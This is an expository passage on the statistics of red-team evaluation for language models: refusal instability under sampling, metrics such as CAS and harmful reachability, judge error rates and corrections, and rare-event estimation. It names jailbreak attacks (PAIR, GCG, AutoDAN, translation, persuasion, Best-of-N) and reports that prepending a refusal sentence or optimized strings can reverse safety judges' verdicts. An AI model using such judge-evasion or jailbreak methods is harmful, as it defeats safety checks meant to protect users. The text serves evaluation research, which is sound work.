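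Greedy decoding doesn't remove all the randomness either. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% of the time for Sonnet 4.6. Claude 5 Sonnet, like Opus 4.7, ignores the temperature setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

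Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often chance changes whether a model refuses. The study sent 876 harmful requests to four open models at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws. A judge labelled each answer a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The study counted a request as "flipped" if its five answers did not all get the same label.

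| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |

The mean rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0. Flips at temperature 0 probably come partly from rounding errors in the hardware, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 154 requests (17.6%). Some flips came from the judge, which gave identical texts different labels for 9 of those 154 requests.

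Some flips are to or from a partial answer rather than between safe and harmful. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 24.9% of requests flipped, but this falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Inconsistent answers are also concentrated in certain topics. For 89% of the 112 requests related to copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with 22% of the 118 requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark with many copyright requests will therefore make a model's refusals look less stable.

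Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, all five seeds at 0.7 or above, and ten when mixing temperatures. These numbers come from Llama 3.1 8B and are meant to give at least 97% agreement with the majority label over all the answers collected. This is sensible advice for finding out what a model usually does with a request, but not for detecting rare harmful answers. If a request has a 5% chance of harmful output, the majority label is a refusal, and there is an 86% chance that three answers will all be refusals. An evaluator who only needs the average over many prompts can use one answer per prompt, as the variance formula shows.

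A higher flip rate doesn't imply a higher harmful share. In Larsen's study, compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, possibly because some answers were too incoherent to count. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings, using two Llama 2 models. The success rate they measured for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the probabilities for individual prompts changed. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Those small chances barely affect the average, but they matter a great deal to an attacker who can try many times.

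Other experiments found that the average itself rose with temperature. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0 and increased steadily from there. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that one attack's success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at 1.0, while PAIR's showed no clear trend. So evaluators have to measure the effect of temperature separately for each model and attack.

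The way refusals begin may be part of the explanation. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of the 91 greedy refusals by Qwen 2.5 opened with the same few words. At temperature 2, far above normal use, 43% of sampled answers to refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of these no longer began with any known refusal phrase. A different opening gives the model a chance to continue differently, though it doesn't by itself make the answer harmful.

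### Every time or at least once

An evaluator who collects several answers to each prompt needs a rule for combining them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. No request succeeded when the model answered each one once, but when it answered each one 100 times at temperature 0.8, a judge based on Qwen3 counted half of the requests as successes. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training makes harmful answers improbable but doesn't rule them out.

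That reading is plausible, but the 50% is weak evidence for it. If each answer has a 0.7% chance of success, a request has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 answers. A model that never complied would get the same result if the judge saw all 100 answers and mislabeled 0.7% of harmless answers as harmful.

Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite rule. Their metric, Consistency for Attack Success (CAS), counts a prompt only if all k repeats get a harmful verdict:

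CAS = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k,

where each r is 1 for a harmful verdict and 0 otherwise. If the repeats are independent, the expected rate over many prompts is E[pᵏ]. As k grows, this approaches the fraction of prompts that succeed every time.

The choice of rule can separate models with the same harmful share, as in this hypothetical example with ten answers per prompt:

| Success probabilities | Harmful share | At least once in 10 | All 10 times |
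|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of prompts always succeed | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10% of prompts succeed half the time | 5% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Every prompt succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | practically 0% |

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models. They report in their summary that the stricter rule lowered the success rate by up to 30 percentage points. In their detailed results, going from one verdict to ten lowered the rate by 12 to 24 points across 11 configurations. PAIR's rate, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%.

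These drops are weak evidence of how reliably the prompts work on the models. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, the rate for ten verdicts equalled the rate for one in every configuration. They conclude that inconsistent judging caused the whole decline. A judge that labels a borderline answer harmful half the time will almost never do so ten times in a row, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

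They also describe the usual one-verdict rate as inflated, which is true when a search keeps the first prompt that succeeds and counts that same success as the result. For freshly drawn prompts, one verdict per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average success probability, judge errors aside. In a search, a prompt with a 10% success probability can be accepted after one success and then fail nine times out of ten. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one before accepting a prompt raised the later ten-verdict rate by 12 to 30 points. Testing the accepted prompts again with new answers would also remove the bias, without the stricter rule.

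The right rule depends on who will use the measurement. An attacker who can retry easily and recognise a useful answer needs only one success. Reliability matters more to someone who can't check the answers, risks losing an account after a few attempts, or wants to share a working prompt. A company estimating how many harmful answers its service will produce needs the average share of answers that are harmful, because multiplying it by the number of prompts gives the expected total. Engineers repairing a model may prefer prompts that produce harmful output every time, because they can reproduce the failure.

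The "every time" standard is too lenient a test of whether a model is safe. The third model in the table would score practically 0%, although an attacker would need only 20 tries on average. CAS is better suited to describing an attack prompt than the model the prompt targets.

### Computing the probability instead of sampling it

Detecting a small probability by repeated sampling takes many answers. If a prompt has a 0.2% chance of eliciting harmful output, there is an 82% chance that none of 100 sampled answers will be harmful. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers with one token, Miller recommends that evaluators who can see the model's token probabilities record the probability of the correct token instead of sampling an answer. This removes the second term of the variance.

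Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, do something similar for harmful requests. They define the harmful reachability of a prompt as the total probability of all harmful continuations of length L:

H_L(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over every continuation y of L tokens that the judge labels harmful.

If L covered the whole answer, this would be the per-prompt success probability. No one can compute the sum directly, because a model with tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary has an astronomical number of continuations. Kapoor and colleagues approximate it with bounded continuation analysis:

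1. Starting from the prompt, rank the possible next tokens by probability. Keep the most likely ones until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two.
2. Do the same after each token kept, until the continuations are eight tokens long. There are at most 2⁸ = 256 of them.
3. Have a judge model label each continuation harmful or not.
4. Multiply the token probabilities along each harmful continuation and add up the products.

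In a two-token illustration, a model starts its answer with "I" with probability 0.90 and with "Sure" with probability 0.08. After "Sure", the next word is "here" with probability 0.75, and the judge labels only this continuation harmful. The harmful reachability is therefore 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06. Greedy decoding picks "I" and leads to a refusal, so a test that uses one greedy answer records no harm.

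The method leaves the discarded branches unlabelled, so the result is a lower bound on H_L for that judge. If two tokens always covered at least 99% of the probability, the tree would retain at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of the total. If they sometimes cover less, the tree may retain less than 92%.

To account for attacks, Kapoor and colleagues define generative attack susceptibility, GAS(q), as the highest bounded harmful reachability among the original prompt and the q other prompts an attacker has tried. They tested four open models on 100 harmful requests, first as written and then with 18 jailbreak templates.

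| Model | Greedy ASR, no attack | GAS(0) | ASR, 18 templates | GAS(18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

Without an attack, all four models have the same greedy ASR, but Mistral 7B's harmful reachability is about 50 to 100 times that of the others. Under the attack templates, Mistral and the two Qwen models again have the same ASR, but Mistral's harmful reachability is lower than theirs. The models' order by harmful reachability therefore depends on whether there is an attack, which the ASRs don't show.

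Some of this contrast comes from comparing against greedy decoding. If GAS(0) is an average over the 100 requests and the eight-token labels are right, sampling one answer to each request at temperature 1 should already give about 21 harmful answers for Mistral and hardly any for the others. The calculation has a clearer advantage over sampling for the smaller values, which would take thousands of sampled answers to tell apart. GAS(18) is also a maximum, so it can only rise as the attacker tries more prompts, and it doesn't estimate the share of prompts that elicit harmful output.

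Eight tokens give little basis for judging an answer, because it can open as if complying and then turn into a refusal or something harmless, and a model that reasons before answering may still be in its first line of reasoning. To check the scores, Kapoor and colleagues took 540 combinations of request and template for each model, sampled 100 full answers to each combination, and used a different judge to label them. The rank correlation between harmful reachability and the measured success rate ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. Choosing the template with the highest score for each request made success 2.6 to 7.4 times as likely as choosing a template at random.

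The scores were less reliable for picking a final prompt. Kapoor and colleagues used them to guide TAP, an attack that grows a tree of reworded prompts and discards the weaker branches. Against a version of DeepSeek-R1, the search found at least one successful prompt in 73.3% of runs. When they also used harmful reachability to choose which prompt to submit, only 31.7% of runs succeeded.

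## Deciding which answers count as harmful

Tests can produce millions of answers, so people usually label a small sample at most and automatic judges label the rest.

The judge that needs the least compute is a keyword rule, which looks for phrases common in refusals and counts an answer as harmful if it finds none. A trained classifier learns from answers that people have labelled. Many studies use the one from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A rubric judge is a general language model that follows written grading instructions. Researchers check all three against human labels, although people also disagree. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, three experts labelled 100 answers and agreed on 93% of them. Measured against their majority vote, a keyword rule wrongly flagged 53.2% of the harmless answers, and GPT-4 with a rubric flagged 4.8%. Each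 missed 13.2% of the harmful ones.

### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Keyword rules flag so many harmless answers because a model can avoid refusing and still give no help. An earlier study reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, but most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent.

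Their own judge, StrongREJECT, also scores how useful an answer is. A language model reads the original request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3, which become 0.75 and 0.5, scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales. To get a yes-or-no label, evaluators pick a cut-off, often 0.5.

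Souly and colleagues tested the StrongREJECT judge on 1,361 answers, each rated by five people. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT scored answers 0.012 higher than people did on average, while a keyword rule scored them 0.484 higher. StrongREJECT still gave an average of 0.039 to answers that people rated completely harmless. An error of that size hardly matters for a jailbreak that scores 0.5, but it would hide a harmful share of 0.1%.

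Jailbreaks may make answers less useful. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even when not jailbroken, and on GPT-4o answering harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower answer quality. A keyword rule is therefore likely to overstate success most for the jailbreaks it ranks highest.

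Usefulness is the right standard for only some harms. A recipe for a poison has to be roughly correct to help a poisoner, but a threatening message does harm without containing any accurate information. Human labellers also apply different standards. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) told their labellers to count compliance as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work.

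### Three judges, eight attacks

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much results depend on the judge by running eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They tried each attack on 50 harmful requests per model, or 150 cases per attack. The judges were a keyword rule, a trained classifier, and Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's rubric.

| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
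|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Optimized suffix (GCG) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

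Translation has the highest success rate of any attack under the keyword rule and the classifier, but the lowest under the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such answers contain no refusal phrase and give no help.

Which judge is stricter depends on the type of attack. The classifier found no successes for nested fiction, where the rubric judge found 56, but it found far more than the rubric judge for translation. Even the keyword rule isn't always the most lenient. On Vicuna, it counted 46 of the 50 persuasion requests as successes, while the rubric judge counted all 50. For the other four requests, every answer contained a refusal phrase, but the rubric judge still rated at least one answer to each as harmful.

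The 2.7% for translation is more believable than the 96.0%, but the study has no systematic human labels for checking the rubric judge's accuracy. That judge, Qwen3 30B, also wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it may have rated answers to prompts it had helped produce more highly. When an attack produced several answers, the judges didn't always assess the same one. The keyword rule accepted any answer without a refusal phrase, while a separate scorer picked one answer for the classifier.

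The search procedure also mattered. Under the rubric judge, rewriting initially beat nested fiction on Vicuna by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues cut rewriting from five searches to one and raised nested fiction from one answer per request to five, nested fiction led by 66% to 16%.

In the experiment with 100 answers to each unaltered request, the success rate was 50% with the rubric judge, 80% with the classifier and 100% with the keyword rule. Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing words from the request. An informal check by hand gave a rate of about 42%, so errors by the rubric judge probably don't account for most of the 50%.

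### How judge errors swamp a small share

Let α be the true harmful share. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of harmful answers it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of harmless answers it flags. Correctly flagged answers make up TPR × α of the total, and wrongly flagged ones make up FPR × (1 − α). The expected measured rate is therefore

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

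Suppose α is 0.1%, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 1%. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore 1.09%, and about 92% of the flagged answers are harmless. A model with half the true share of harmful answers would score 1.04%, so the measured rate barely distinguishes the two models.

Many judges have worse error rates than this. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 answers from HarmBench, each labeled by three people. By majority vote, the labelers marked 270 answers (45.3%) as harmful. The counts and false-positive rates below follow from Gao's published accuracy figures.

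| Judge | Answers flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 315 (52.9%) | 97.4% | 16.0% |
| Phi 3.5 mini with a rubric | 216 (36.2%) | 64.8% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with a rubric | 50 (8.4%) | 17.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B with a rubric | 18 (3.0%) | 5.9% | 0.6% |

The success rate for the same answers thus ranges from 3% to 53%. Gao concludes that the classifier flags too many answers and the language models miss too many harmful ones. Phi fits this pattern only partly, because its flags were false more often than the classifier's. The language models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B each agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time.

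Gao then put a refusal sentence in front of answers that each judge had correctly flagged as harmful. This reversed 39% to 88% of the language models' verdicts but only 0.4% of the classifier's. A rubric judge could therefore rate a model as safe when it apologizes and then complies. Strings of characters optimized against the classifier's weights, however, reversed 21 of 30 of its verdicts. An attack that uses the judge to guide its search may similarly find the judge's mistakes instead of the model's. *JailbreakBench* bars entrants from using its judge for this reason.

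Repeated tries make at least one false positive more likely. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in k tries is 1 − (1 − FPR)ᵏ, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate. With an FPR of 1% and 100 tries per request, the judge will wrongly mark about 63% of requests as broken. If the FPR is instead 2% on half the requests and zero on the rest, the average is still 1%, but the share wrongly marked falls to about 43%.

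Real errors do cluster in this way. Biroli had two judges label the same 12 million answers from Qwen 2.5 3B. The success rate per answer was 4.4% under the first judge, 0.3% under the HarmBench classifier, and 0.12% when both had to agree. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all of the first judge's successes were false and made up about 1.4% of the answers.

Schwinn and colleagues found a similar problem with Best-of-N, which can make up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives. They also report that judges are barely better than chance on attacked models' answers. This result applies only to difficult cases, because people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which left out most plain refusals. The problem is still serious, since every counted success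 is a flagged answer. Adding more judges may not solve it, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the measured rate can be solved for the true share:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator (1978), which corrects estimates of how common a disease is when the diagnostic test makes errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language model judges. People label a sample of answers, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's to estimate the TPR and FPR, then uses the formula to correct the measured rate. If the measured rate is 30%, the TPR 90% and the FPR 10%, the corrected share is (30 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 25%.

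The estimated error rates are uncertain too. For n judged answers with a measured rate of m, and a separate human-labelled sample of n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful answers, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − α)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + α² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. When α is small, the second term limits the precision of the estimate. In the example with a true share of 0.1%, an evaluator with unlimited judged answers and 1,000 harmless answers with human labels would still have a standard error of 0.35 percentage points, more than three times the share itself. On average, the judge would wrongly flag about 10 of the 1,000. If it flags 7, the corrected share is 0.44%. If it flags 11 or more, which happens about 42% of the time, the corrected share is negative and the evaluator has to report zero.

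Reducing the standard error to 0.05 points would take about 50,000 labelled harmless answers. Labelling about 4,000 randomly drawn answers by hand would give the same precision without a judge. The correction is therefore useful for shares of 20% or 50%, but not for a share well below the judge's false-positive rate.

The correction also fails when the TPR and FPR are close. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the variance grows with the inverse square of their difference. For Gao's weakest judge, the difference is about 0.05, so the correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by about 19.

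For small shares, having people read the flagged answers is more efficient. Multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the fraction of flagged answers that are truly harmful, gives TPR × α. In the example, people would read 1,089 answers instead of 100,000 and confirm about 90 as harmful. That gives a share of 0.09%, which is slightly too low because the judge missed 10 harmful answers. Correcting for those would require estimating the TPR, which is difficult because harmful answers are very hard to find among the 98,911 that the judge did not flag.

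Gao, and Schwinn and colleagues, both recommend multiplying the reported rate by the classifier's precision. The precision has to come from the same test, because it depends on the true share of harmful answers. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 83.5% on Gao's answers, of which 45% were harmful. With the same error rates and a true share of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.6% and the measured rate would be 16.1%. An evaluator who used the published 83.5% would correct that rate to 13.4%, more than 100 times the true share.

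*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. Checking answers that the judge flagged gives a fair estimate of its precision. If the answers are instead a random sample of harmless ones and the judge gets all of them right, its false positive rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Errors that differ between models and inputs

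Judge errors can distort a comparison between two models because they don't always affect both equally. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. For one model, the judge's true positive rate is 76% and its false positive rate is 16%, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the other, they are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%, so the second model looks less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two.

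Judges' error rates vary between models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the judge Llama Guard agreed with people on 77% of DeepSeek 7B's answers and 93% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found that the resulting attack success rates differed by up to 24% for some models and up to 25% for some attacks.

Correcting every model's results with the same judge error rates can make a comparison worse. Fiedler tested this on two models, using a judge that decided whether their answers to biology exam questions were correct. The judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. A correction that used shared error rates ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Each model therefore needs its own human-labelled sample. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) publishes separate error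 rates for each model and type of harm, though its 600 labelled answers leave few for each.

The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4% of hazardous answers and flags 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates held for every model, a model that gave only safe answers would still have 37.9% of them counted as harmful. The benchmark therefore grades models relative to a fixed reference, but the paper acknowledges that the errors may not cancel, because they can vary by model and by attack.

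Altered inputs make harmfulness harder to judge because they can garble the answer. A model that can't interpret the question may request clarification or produce incoherent text on the same topic. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes incoherent answers to prompts containing unreadable strings. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), models sometimes treated the altered request as a puzzle to decipher, and the judge counted the result as a successful attack. A judge can easily mistake such answers for compliance because they contain the vocabulary of the harmful request and no refusal.

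Some defences also produce harmless answers that get flagged as harmful. Circuit breaking trains a model to produce meaningless text when it begins to write something harmful. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* reports a false-positive rate of 43% for a model with this defence, compared with 3% for Claude 3 Opus and 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are presumably shares of the flagged answers, since an attack with thousands of tries would otherwise appear to succeed on almost every request. Without human checks, the defended model would look much more vulnerable than it is.

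When evaluators widen a neighbourhood to include heavier edits, the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) can rise. Suppose the true share of harmful answers is 0.1% for both light and heavy edits, and the judge catches 90% of them. If its FPR is 0.5% for light edits and 2% for heavy edits, the measured shares are 0.6% and 2.1%. The heavy edits seem more than three times as dangerous, although the model is equally vulnerable to both. Human labels for answers at each strength of edit would expose the error, and labelling comprehension failures separately would keep many garbled answers out of the harmful count.

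## Estimating shares too small for direct sampling

If 0.1% of the altered versions of a request elicit harmful answers, an evaluator who draws 1,000 of them at random will see no harmful answer more than a third of the time, and will estimate the share as zero. Shares far below 0.1% can still matter for a widely used model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, one harmful answer per million messages would mean 2,500 a day.

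### What direct sampling can establish

Direct sampling draws inputs from the distribution of interest and counts the harmful answers. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval then gives the range of shares compatible with that count. For k harmful answers in n independent draws, the lower limit is the share at which k or more harmful answers would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the share at which k or fewer would. For 12 harmful answers in 1,000 draws, these limits are the 0.6% and 2.1% mentioned earlier.

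When k is zero, the lower limit is zero too, so evaluators often put the whole 5% on the upper side. If the true share is S, the chance of n harmless answers in a row is (1 − S)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for S gives the upper bound

S = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 harmless answers, the bound is 0.3%. Nazeri and colleagues keep 2.5% on each side even when k is zero, which gives about 3.7/n. Judge errors also loosen the bound. If the judge misses 10% of harmful answers, 3/n becomes 3.3/n.

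Showing that a share is below one in a million takes about three million answers, none of them harmful. If one is harmful, the upper bound on the share rises to about 1.6 in a million.

Estimating the share takes even more draws than bounding it. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the share S, as √((1 − S)/S) for one draw. Using n draws divides this by √n. For small shares, the relative error is then roughly one over the square root of the expected number of harmful answers. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 harmful answers, or 100 million draws when the share is one in a million.

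### Certificates for a stated distribution

A confidence interval can serve as a certificate if the evaluator states exactly which distribution the prompts came from. *Lumos* provides a programming language for specifying that distribution. The programmer describes the possible prompts as a graph, which might have questions as nodes and edges between questions with similar meanings. The program picks a random part of the graph, such as a path through several related questions, and fills in a template to produce a prompt or a whole conversation. The Clopper-Pearson interval is valid because the program draws each prompt independently from the same distribution.

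One of the resulting certificates puts the chance that Qwen3 4B reveals private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts at 24% or more, with 95% confidence. To get this result, the system combined random prompts with a separate program that computes guarantees about all the answers a model might give to a given prompt. Another certificate puts the chance that a vision model gives unsafe advice about right turns in the rain at 90% or more.

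Both certify failure, which takes far less sampling than certifying safety. With ordinary counting, 19 failures in 50 prompts are enough to set a lower limit of 24% on the failure rate, but an upper limit of 0.001% requires about 300,000 prompts with no failures.

A certificate applies directly only to the stated distribution, but it implies a weaker limit for similar ones. If a group of users sends no prompt more than ten times as often as the certified distribution does, their rate of harmful answers is at most ten times the certified limit, so a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. But an attacker can send the same prompt every time. If that prompt appears once in ten million draws from the certified distribution, the multiplier is ten million and the certificate gives no protection. The certificate also stops applying if the developer changes the model or its settings, and it relies on the judge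 to decide which answers are harmful.

### Multi-level splitting

Direct sampling spends almost all its draws on harmless cases. Multi-level splitting, the method that Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks, instead approaches the rare cases in stages. It uses their function s, which reaches zero at a violation, to score how close each input is to violating the property. With 1,000 altered pictures for an image classifier, the procedure works like this:

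1. Draw 1,000 pictures from the neighbourhood and compute s for each.
2. Set a threshold that the highest-scoring 10% pass, and discard the other 900.
3. Copy the 100 survivors at random until there are 1,000 pictures again.
4. Change each copy with a Markov chain, a sequence of small random steps. If a step leads to a picture outside the neighbourhood or below the threshold, reject it and keep the old picture. After enough steps, the copies have spread out over the region above the threshold.
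5. Return to step 2 and set a higher threshold, until the threshold reaches zero.

The probability of a violation is the product of the chances of passing each threshold, given that the picture passed the one before:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_last).

If the thresholds are −8, −6, −4.5, −3, −1.5 and 0, and a tenth of the pictures pass at each stage, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, even though each stage only involves measuring a share of one in ten. The last factor can differ from 0.1. If 400 of the 1,000 pictures at the sixth stage have scores of zero or more, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4, or four in a million.

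With 1,000 independent pictures at each stage, each factor would have a relative error of about 9.5%, and the product of all six about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million draws for the same precision. If each copy takes 100 steps, splitting runs the network about 500,000 times. For a violation ten times rarer, splitting needs one more stage of about 100,000 runs, while direct sampling needs roughly ten times as many draws.

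Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Other researchers had already identified the 172 of 500 stated properties that the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion direct draws found none for eight of them. Splitting typically took about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for direct sampling. The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where it agreed with direct sampling whenever violations were common enough to compare the two.

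The precision in the worked example assumes that the Markov chains mix perfectly. If the copies stay too close to their parents, the pictures in a stage aren't independent and the estimate can be biased. In the collision tests, keeping 10% of the samples at each stage worked well, but keeping a larger share biased the estimates for the rarest violations. If no violation exists, the procedure never ends, because the threshold approaches zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report zero, so a reported zero means "below the minimum" and doesn't prove that violations are impossible.

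Text makes every step harder. A judge that only labels answers harmful or harmless gives no intermediate thresholds, so the evaluator needs a graded score that rises as inputs get closer to ones that elicit harmful output. In the earlier example of 44 bad versions among 43.7 million, splitting saves nothing if the model refuses the versions next to a bad one as firmly as it refuses the others.

### Importance sampling

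Importance sampling changes the distribution itself. The evaluator draws from a proposal distribution q that favours harmful cases, and then corrects for having done so. Each harmful case counts not as 1 but as its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the original distribution p divided by its probability under q:

Ŝ = (1/n) Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i), with each x_i drawn from q.

The average of this estimate over many repetitions is the true share, provided that q can produce every harmful case that p can.

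In a hypothetical neighbourhood, 0.1% of draws contain a certain unusual phrasing. These versions elicit harmful output 10% of the time, and the others never do. The harmful share is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, so 1,000 direct draws have a 90% chance of producing no harmful output. If the evaluator instead takes 500 of the 1,000 draws from the unusual versions, about 50 of them elicit harmful output. Each of the 50 gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, to correct for the oversampling. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives one in 10,000. The relative error of this estimate is about 14%, and direct sampling would need more than 500,000 draws to match it.

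Without the weights, the result would be 50 in 1,000, or 5%. This is the correct rate for a mixture that is half unusual phrasings, but it is 500 times the share the evaluator wanted to measure. Many attack success rates are unweighted rates like this one, because attacks are designed to find prompts that elicit harmful output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that any method of finding bad inputs can become an importance sampler if the evaluator can compute the ratio. The ratio isn't available for a human attacker or a long adaptive search, because nobody knows how likely the search was to produce a given prompt.

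The weights can also make nearly every estimate inaccurate, even though the estimates average out to the true share. If one in 10,000 of the ordinary versions in the example also elicits harmful output, the true share is about two in 10,000, half of it from each group. Only 500 of the 1,000 draws are ordinary, so there is a 95% chance that none of them elicits harmful output and the estimate is about one in 10,000, half the true value. In the other 5% of cases, usually a single ordinary version elicits harmful output. Its weight is 0.999/0.5, or almost 2, which raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000, ten times the true value.

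The evaluator gets no warning in the 95% of runs that come out too low, because the missed answers do not appear in the data and the computed standard error is still 14%. Bai and colleagues describe the same problem for a rare event with two separate regions when the proposal targets only one of them. They solve it by finding every region and mixing proposals, one for each. They can do this systematically because they study simpler networks whose inputs follow a normal distribution. For text, an evaluator rarely knows whether another region exists.

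### Rare inputs to small transformers

A harmful answer can be rare because few inputs elicit it, or because the model seldom gives it in response to a particular input. Wu and Hilton isolate the first kind by running models at temperature 0, so that only the input is random. They use three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions that draw each token independently, for instance from tokens common in Spanish text or in Python code. The rare event is the model picking a particular next token.

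The selected target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, estimated from about 4.3 billion direct draws. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so direct sampling would almost always have returned zero.

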